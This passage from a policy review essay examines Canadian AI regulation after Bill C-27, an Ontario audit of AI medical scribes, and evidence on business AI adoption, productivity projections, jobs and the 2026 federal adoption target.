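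Financial regulation has a mixed record with fast-moving industries. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs, based on a working paper for the OECD, compares today's digital regulators with the financial regulators who struggled before the 2008 crisis with firms that operated across borders and innovated faster than the law. No large Canadian bank failed in that crisis, which supports Schwanen's choice of model. But Canadian regulators supervised banks closely as well as setting broad principles, so the banks' survival doesn't show that the principles alone would have been enough.

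For now, the rules on AI differ sharply between industries. The law firm Blakes, in *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management*, notes that no Canadian government has enacted rules on AI in the private sector except Quebec's, whose privacy law requires openness about automated decisions. From May 2027, a bank that scores borrowers with AI will have to meet E-23, while an unregulated online lender could use the same model without doing so.

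### Thirteen markets

Harvey Naglie, a former policy adviser at Ontario's finance ministry, is more concerned with inconsistent rules than with strict ones. *Canada's AI Coordination Gap* (Naglie 2026) argues that provinces and agencies are developing separate privacy and purchasing requirements, so a small firm must prove the same things repeatedly to sell across Canada. He proposes a federal baseline rather than identical laws, with mutual recognition and common templates for documents such as risk assessments, so that a supplier who satisfies one government has largely satisfied the others.

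Naglie would give the job to the Committee on Internal Trade, where the federal, provincial and territorial governments already negotiate over trade barriers. He knows that such bodies tend to drift, so he wants a public work plan with deadlines. Ottawa could also make some of its program funding conditional on provinces aligning their standards. That would give the committee some leverage, though provinces may resent federal conditions on how they buy software.

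Naglie overstates how much the failure of Bill C-27 contributed to the problem. Quebec adopted its new privacy law in 2021 and Ontario enacted its law on public-sector AI in late 2024, both before prorogation. AIDA would not have settled how provinces buy AI for their own hospitals and offices. He also does not estimate what the duplication costs.

Stevenson and da Mota reach a similar position in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. They want Ottawa to coordinate existing rules before it writes new ones. Naglie goes somewhat further, since he also wants a modern federal baseline for AI oversight.

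### What happened with AI scribes

AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, spread through Canadian health care while Canada had no general AI law, so they offer some evidence on whether existing rules suffice. In April 2026 Will Falk, a fellow at the institute, argued in *Governing Generative AI* (Falk 2026) that over-regulation was now the greater danger in health care, and that existing privacy, liability and insurance arrangements had "proved adequate". He would regulate a system according to how much clinical judgment it replaces and monitor its errors in use, much as a hospital supervises a medical student.

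Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, published an audit the following month and presented it in June to the institute's working group on the health sector. The group's statement, *Scaling Up* (C.D. Howe Institute 2026), summarizes the results. Provincial staff tested AI scribes from 20 vendors and found at least one problem with each. More than half produced incorrect medical information, such as the wrong medication. Nine invented content and six left material out. When the province's purchasing agency chose the vendors, it gave little weight to accuracy, security or bias. It relied heavily on the vendors' own claims and did not require a live demonstration.

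These figures count vendors with at least one problem, not errors per note, so they don't measure how often a patient's record would be wrong. The tests covered products in use through the summer of 2025, and the software has changed since. The institute's press release, *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI's Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada's Commercialization Opportunity* (2026), describes the result imprecisely when it attributes some incorrect medical information to all 20 products.

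Even so, the audit counts against Falk's word "adequate". Liability law may compensate a patient after an injury, but it didn't lead the province to check the products before offering them to clinicians. The audit is a weak argument for AIDA, however. Spence's remedies are mostly better purchasing: independent security checks, live demonstrations, formal bias tests, and confirmation from the clinician that someone has read the note. A province can adopt all of these without an AI statute, though checking notes carefully uses up some of the time the scribe saves.

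Falk also warns that strict approval rules push staff towards unapproved tools, and cites British doctors who turned to ChatGPT. But a lack of approved tools can't be the whole explanation, because the Ontario audit found that public servants overwhelmingly used unapproved generative AI websites even though approved tools existed. It also found that only about 3 percent had completed AI training.

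A national program went better. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organization that promotes digital health, had an advisory group set common requirements and help test vendors. It then offered free one-year licences to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, and more than 10,000 registered within two weeks. Registrations overstate demand because the licences were free, but about 90 percent of clinicians in an independent evaluation called the tool valuable. Roughly three-quarters said it saved time, and about a fifth of those (some 15 percent of the total) used the time to see or take on more patients.

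The working group concluded that Canada's 13 provincial and territorial systems for purchasing and regulation are the main obstacle to turning this early success into a Canadian industry. Its members disagreed about the solution. Some wanted a single central buyer, similar to the national shipbuilding strategy, while another thought the divisions were too deeply rooted in Canadian federalism for purchasing reform to fix. They also disagreed over whether to follow countries such as England and Germany or to build a Canadian sandbox and national purchasing system.

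The participants included people from AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Moderna, GE Healthcare, Philips and several consultancies, but nobody from a patient organization. They took part in a personal capacity, though many work for companies that would gain from a single national market. One participant did raise the patient's side, citing a physician who declined to see someone who had asked not to have an AI scribe in the room.

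Naglie (2026) took up the statement in September in *Canada Built the AI. Now Build the Market*, which proposes a common qualification framework for health AI, with shared evidence requirements on safety, privacy, cybersecurity and performance. A company would qualify once instead of 13 times. This is in some tension with Falk, who wants regulators to judge performance in use rather than compliance with fixed specifications before sale. Given the audit, Naglie's proposal seems the safer starting point for tools that a government selects, and it still allows monitoring afterwards.

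### AIDA's critics on both sides

Many people outside the institute criticized AIDA while Parliament could still change it, and one group thought it too weak. The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, joined researchers at McGill and Princeton in arguing that Canada had put far more effort into developing AI than into regulating it. In *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*, Hemmadi reports that advocates and academics objected that the bill ignored collective harms and had a watered-down enforcement system. Because AIDA counted only harm to individuals, a system that slightly distorted what millions of voters read might have harmed no single person enough to qualify.

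That objection also applies to Schwanen's alternative. Laws on liability and discrimination usually require an identifiable victim, and updating them one at a time could leave the same gap.

In the law journal article *Regulating AI in Canada*, Scassa (2023) critically examines AIDA and notes that it would have set obligations on the use of anonymized data in AI. Those obligations lapsed with AIDA, and Bill C-36 doesn't replace them. Anyone who wants to open more data to AI developers, as Sen does, has to account for their absence.

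Other critics objected to how the government wrote the bill. In the Mondaq article *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, the law firm McInnes Cooper recalls that AIDA surprised many people and came without significant consultation with industry or civil society. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber describe a series of missed opportunities that delayed the act until it died. They also criticize how closely the government tied it to economic development. Schwanen has nearly the opposite complaint, as he wants growth to have more weight in AI policy.

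Market-oriented critics wanted the federal government to hold back on regulating AI. In a 2024 paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman advised Canada to wait and follow large trading partners such as the United States and Britain. Wudrick (2024) argued in the Globe and Mail that AI develops so fast that laws could be obsolete before they take effect. Waiting spares firms the cost of a Canadian rule that later conflicts with an American one, but it leaves Canadians relying on whatever protection other countries choose.

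The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, came closest to what Schwanen and Wyonch would later write. Its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee*, submitted in March 2024 while AIDA was still in committee, linked the bill to Canada's poor productivity and slow uptake of AI. ITIF recommended strengthening existing laws, or at least narrowing AIDA. When Schwanen and Wyonch wrote two years later, there was no AI bill left to amend.

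### Whether policymakers listened

Federal policy has since moved in a direction Schwanen and Wyonch would largely welcome. The law firm BLG (2026) says the June 2026 strategy, "AI for All", relies on existing frameworks and targeted legal reform and does not revive AIDA. Lawyers quoted in Mach's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (2026) likewise expect safeguards to come through several laws. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the Government of Canada, like Schwanen and Wyonch, puts wider use of AI at the centre of its economic plan.

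There is no direct evidence that the memos caused any of this. Ottawa received more than 11,000 submissions on the strategy and advice from a 28-member task force, and ITIF, Sookman and others had been making related arguments since 2024. The government also went against Schwanen on the fundamental right to privacy. Walsh, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that the strategy proposes to put this right into law.

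The institute has access to the officials concerned. In May 2025 it held a conference, *Artificial Intelligence*, with CIFAR, a research organization that runs part of Canada's AI strategy. The program listed Mark Schaan, the senior Privy Council Office official responsible for AI, as the keynote speaker, and an assistant deputy minister from the industry department on a panel with Scassa. Officials at such an event hear from the institute's critics as well as its authors, and Schwanen's op-ed appeared more than six months later.

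## AI and productivity: the 2026 study of business adoption

Wyonch's April 2026 Commentary is the institute's most thorough study of what Canada would gain if more businesses used AI. She expects large gains only if firms reorganize their work, and not for a decade or more. Her Canadian evidence dates from 2025, and newer figures contradict her finding that adoption was slowing.

### Why the gains may come late

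Economists call the expected pattern the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. A firm that adopts AI has to organize its data, train staff and change how people work. This effort creates intangible assets, which GDP statistics only partly count, so the costs show up before the benefits. When the assets later produce goods and services that the statistics do count, productivity growth can look higher than it is.

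Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million of output a year. It takes five of them off their normal work for a year to prepare for AI, and output falls to $9.5 million. Measured productivity falls 5 percent, although the firm now owns something useful. If output reaches $10.8 million once the five return, productivity is 8 percent above its starting level but almost 14 percent above its low point.

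The eventual gain depends on how much firms change. Wyonch borrows a three-stage sequence from Joël Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo. Firms first *replace* older tools within their existing routines, as when a chatbot drafts letters that a clerk used to write. They then *reimagine* their processes and business models around the technology, as factory owners eventually did with electric motors. Finally, they *recombine* AI with other technologies to make new inventions possible. Wyonch places AI early in the first stage.

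Most studies of generative AI measure that first stage. Wyonch cites a review of these studies by Coupé and Wu, which found an average productivity gain of 17 percent in the tasks or departments that used the tools. The gain to the whole economy is much smaller. If AI makes people 17 percent more productive in a tenth of a firm's work, the firm's overall productivity rises by about 1.5 percent. If firms that make up an eighth of the economy achieve this gain, national productivity rises by less than 0.2 percent.

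The J-curve is hard to test early on, because a technology that never pays off would also start with costs and no gains. Wyonch uses the curve to explain the findings of a 2025 study by Challapally and colleagues, in which 60 percent of companies had evaluated custom AI systems but only 5 percent had put one into production. She sees the failed pilots partly as experiments that build knowledge for later, but concedes that firms that give up may be less likely to try again. A better test would follow adopters for several years to see whether they become more productive than similar firms.

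*Waiting for Takeoff* (Vu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Dais, linked a mandatory Statistics Canada technology survey to tax records and compared firms that adopted AI in 2020 or 2021 with firms that did not. It measured total factor productivity, the output that a firm's labour, capital and other inputs don't explain. Adopters were 10 to 35 percent more productive, but they had been ahead before they adopted AI. Most of the models showed no significant effect from AI in the year or two after adoption. The main model showed adopters' productivity growing more slowly than that of other firms in 2021 and 2022.

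The J-curve predicts a dip after adoption, but this result is only weak support for it. The method assumes that both groups would have followed similar paths without AI, yet Vu and colleagues' own estimates show a significant difference in growth in 2017, before either group had adopted it. The period also includes the pandemic and mostly precedes generative AI. The study is more useful as a warning against crediting AI with the high productivity of the firms that use it. The Bank of Canada's *The AI transformation*, published in September 2026, still describes AI's effect on output and jobs as uncertain.

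### How many businesses use AI

Wyonch's adoption figures come from a quarterly government survey of business conditions. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2025) reports that 12.2 percent of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the year before the second quarter of 2025, twice the share of a year earlier. The agency's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) reports that in the third quarter, 14.5 percent planned to use AI over the next 12 months and two-thirds did not.

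Planned use was only 2.3 percentage points above actual use, which had risen 6.1 points the year before. Wyonch concluded that adoption was slowing and might fall in some industries. But businesses had already underestimated their future use of AI once. In the third quarter of 2024, 10.6 percent planned to use it, and by the following spring 12.2 percent had done so. Use exceeded plans again the next year. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) puts use at 19.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up 7 points from a year earlier.

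Comparing businesses' plans with their past use predicted changes in AI use better in some industries than in others. It indicated declines in both wholesale trade and professional services, but use fell only in wholesale trade, from 10.6 to 7.9 percent, and rose slightly in professional services, to 32.4 percent. The provincial figures are less reliable. Wyonch reports a gap of almost 40 points between use and plans in New Brunswick's information and cultural industries, which is probably due mostly to the small number of respondents.

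Wyonch acknowledges that she has only two observations and complains of "shockingly little information" on how businesses use AI. The survey has since ended, and its replacement, the TechStat program, will publish its first business figures in 2027.

Among the businesses with no plans to use AI in 2025, 78.1 percent said it was not relevant to what they produced. Another 11.3 percent cited a lack of knowledge, and 8.1 percent cited privacy or security. Only 2.2 percent, or about 1.5 percent of all businesses, cited laws and regulations. Wyonch accepts that existing rules are not keeping many firms from using AI. This counts against the view, held by some of the institute's authors, that clearer or lighter rules would increase adoption.

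Rules may matter more to the firms closest to serious use of AI, since a business that sees no purpose in it has little reason to find out what the law allows. When Statistics Canada asked more broadly about barriers in 2026, 21.9 percent of businesses in information and cultural industries and 17.6 percent in health care and social assistance cited regulatory concerns. Clearer rules could help in these industries, but they would do little for a roofing company that sees no use for AI.

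Some companies of that kind seem to be changing their minds. Investment Executive's *Businesses cheery ahead of trade spat* reports that in the survey's final round, in the summer of 2026, 79.1 percent of businesses without plans to use AI saw no application for it, almost the same share as before. But the share of businesses without such plans had fallen from 66.7 to 52.7 percent in a year, so the share of all businesses that saw no application for AI fell from about 52 to 42 percent. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that planned use more than doubled from 2024 to 2026.

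Chawla and Arnburg (2026), in *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, analysed answers from 314 firms in December 2025. Of these, 8 percent reported significant use of AI in their operations, 21 percent moderate use, and 29 percent infrequent or experimental use. The adoption rate could therefore be 8 percent counting only significant use, 29 percent including moderate use, or 58 percent including infrequent or experimental use. About 70 percent of the business leaders used AI themselves in a typical week, which fits Wyonch's observation that Canadians use AI heavily as individuals while their employers lag.

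Much business use of AI appears to be at the replace stage. In a separate survey for the Privacy Commissioner, reported by the Western Standard, the most common use among adopters was research and drafting documents. But 40.1 percent of adopters in Statistics Canada's 2025 survey had developed new workflows. Some of these may be early steps towards reimagining the business, although the survey doesn't show how large the changes were.

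### What happens to jobs

In 2025, 89.4 percent of AI adopters told Statistics Canada that AI had not changed the size of their workforce, 6.3 percent that it had reduced it and 4.3 percent that it had increased it. Wyonch points out that most adopters said AI had reduced employees' tasks only slightly or not at all, and suggests that firms overestimate the labour they will save. But almost 38 percent reported a moderate or large reduction in tasks. Those firms may have used the time to produce more, or may not have adjusted their hiring yet.

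Wyonch also cites American research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that seems to point the other way. They estimate a 16 percent relative decline in employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, while employment held steady for more experienced workers. Both findings could be true. The Canadian survey counts businesses, and about 91 percent of Canadian firms have fewer than 20 employees, according to Chawla and Arnburg, so a bank that stopped hiring graduates would barely affect the result. A firm that hired fewer juniors and kept more of its older staff could also truthfully report no change.

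The institute's earlier view appears in a 2017 paper by Matthias Oschinski and Wyonch. Wyonch still relies on it for the claims that markets adjust to new technology over time and that widespread unemployment is unlikely. In her account, a firm automates a task only if the machine is worth its cost, which depends partly on the firm's size and the competition it faces. Higher productivity then raises incomes and demand, which creates other jobs. Total employment falls only if innovation outpaces the growth in demand.

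That is a reasonable argument about total employment, but it is little help in identifying which workers the adjustment hurts. New jobs in other occupations may not help a graduate who trained for an occupation that has stopped recruiting. The 2017 paper also predates generative AI, which can do much of the writing and coding that junior staff used to learn from.

Among businesses planning to use AI, the share that expected it to reduce employment rose from 9.4 percent in 2024 to 12.2 percent in 2025, while the share expecting an increase fell from 11.1 to 7.3 percent, according to Statistics Canada. In Chawla and Arnburg's survey, 18 percent of firms expect to employ fewer people over three years because of AI, and 9 percent expect to employ more. Among firms with at least 20 employees, 21 percent expect cuts. Firms have also misjudged their own use of AI, so the direction of these forecasts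 probably deserves more weight than the exact numbers.

### Why adoption comes before data centres

Wyonch cites an estimate that product categories related to AI investment accounted for 37 percent of real GDP growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. She doubts that Canada could gain as much from building AI infrastructure, because most of the equipment comes from abroad and GDP counts only domestic production. If a $1 billion data centre contains $600 million of imported equipment, building it adds about $400 million to GDP. The construction jobs end when the data centre opens, and running it takes few people. Its effect on productivity then depends on what businesses do with the computing power.

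Canada also can't match American spending. Five American technology companies put about $342 billion into capital projects in 2025. Ottawa has announced $2 billion over five years for its sovereign computing strategy, or $400 million a year. Even before converting currencies, the companies' annual spending is more than 800 times as large.

In *AI Is Starting to Trend in Canada. Why Isn’t Productivity?* (2026), the C.D. Howe Institute's press release for the study, Wyonch calls data centres necessary for competitiveness but expects bigger gains from adoption and new business models. She would attract private investment through faster tax write-offs, simultaneous permit reviews and sites that governments have screened in advance for energy supply and environmental effects. She would also use public money to help give small firms, nonprofits and academic researchers access to computing.

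This ranking assumes that Canadian businesses can rent foreign computing power on reasonable terms. If suppliers restricted access or raised prices sharply, domestic capacity would be worth more than its contribution to GDP suggests. The case for adoption doesn't depend on that assumption, because computers in Canada or abroad produce nothing unless they are used.

Besides clearer rules and wider access to data, Wyonch recommends improving AI literacy, training mid-career workers and helping smaller firms. The 2026 data support the training proposal particularly well. Among businesses with one to four employees, 19.9 percent used AI, which is close to the average for all businesses. But only 24 percent of those small users had trained existing employees, compared with 68.1 percent of users with 100 or more employees, according to Statistics Canada. If the J-curve is right, many small firms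 have adopted AI without making the investment that would later raise their productivity.

### The productivity projection

Wyonch takes her projection for Canada from a 2025 OECD working paper by Filippucci and colleagues. They model how many firms in each G7 country will use AI within ten years and how much this will add to labour productivity growth, under different assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and how much it improves. In their scenarios, Canada's adoption rate reaches 32 to 62 percent, adding 0.35 to 1.13 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Adoption in Canada Could Reach 48% by 2036* gives the medium case, in which AI spreads as quickly as computers and the internet did and keeps improving.

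Adding *a* percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years raises output per hour by (1 + a/100)¹⁰ − 1, compared with what it would otherwise have been.

| Projection for Canada | Adoption after ten years | Added to annual growth | Extra output per hour after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 32% | 0.35 points | 3.6% |
| Medium case | 48% | 0.9 points | 9.4% |
| High end | 62% | 1.13 points | 11.9% |

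The medium case would nearly double the 1 percent annual growth that Canada averaged between 2000 and 2019. Even the high end would leave growth well below the 3 percent of the 1960s and 1970s.

Adding the same gain to growth every year is a simplification, and it fits poorly with the J-curve. If the medium gain started at zero and rose steadily to 1.8 points a year, the total after ten years would be about the same, but after five years output per hour would be only a little over 2 percent higher, instead of about 4.6 percent. A government that judged its AI policy after one term could easily conclude that the policy had failed.

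Other forecasts differ even more. For the United States, Wyonch cites estimates that range from less than 1 percent in total over a decade (Acemoglu) to 1.5 percent a year (Goldman Sachs), or about 16 percent over the same period. In the OECD projection, Canada ranks second in the G7 for adoption but only third or fourth for productivity growth, and in some scenarios Germany gains more with slightly fewer adopters. Wyonch doesn't explain the difference, though it matters for her argument because it implies that raising the adoption rate alone won't close the gap with other countries.

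### The 60 percent target

The federal strategy of June 2026 aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from roughly 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, according to the Canadian Science Policy Centre editorial *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (2026). This target looks very ambitious next to the OECD projection. It is well above the medium case of 48 percent and close to the top of the ten-year range, and it is set for two years sooner than the end of that range.

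But the two figures probably measure different things. The starting point of 12 percent matches Statistics Canada's figure for the share of businesses that used AI at all in producing goods or services. According to Wyonch, the OECD projection concerns high-intensity use in core business functions, which only 2 to 6 percent of firms across the G7 had reached. The C.D. Howe Institute's graphic refers only to adoption, without specifying high-intensity use.

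The target is much less demanding on Statistics Canada's measure. Going from 19.2 percent in 2026 to 60 percent in 2034 requires an increase of about 5 points a year, and adoption rose by an average of 6.5 points a year over the past two years. Progress may get harder, since 40 percent of businesses still told Statistics Canada in 2026 that AI was not relevant to them. If none of them changed their minds, every other business would have to adopt AI to reach 60 percent. Even then, businesses could be using AI only lightly, and Canada could see little of the projected productivity growth.

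The CSPC editorial calls the adoption target "made for the headlines" and objects to the implication that productivity and jobs will follow once enough businesses adopt AI. Wyonch's analysis supports much of this criticism. She wants more adoption, but she expects the large gains to come from redesigned businesses. A simple count of adopters gives a firm that has rebuilt its operations the same weight as one that uses a chatbot.

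In *All in at the AI casino*, written for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, Mertins-Kirkwood (2026) goes further and calls widespread adoption a costly bet, with immediate harms and elusive benefits. He understates the benefits, given the gains researchers have measured in particular tasks, but he is right that economy-wide gains have yet to appear. Conservatives and independent experts raised a more practical objection when Canada's AI strategy came out, calling it "very short on details" in Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*.

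The government does not appear to have answered these critics directly. It argues generally that wider AI use will bring economic gains, including 250,000 jobs by 2031, according to 林 (2026) in *加拿大企業AI採用率逼近兩成 產業協會警告面臨高階人才缺口*, a Taiwanese news report. The survey evidence offers little support for the jobs figure so far, since slightly more adopters had cut staff than added staff. However, new jobs could also appear at AI suppliers or in other industries. When TechStat begins publishing in 2027, the government could make the target more meaningful by tracking how many firms use AI, how intensively they use it, and whether they have changed their processes.
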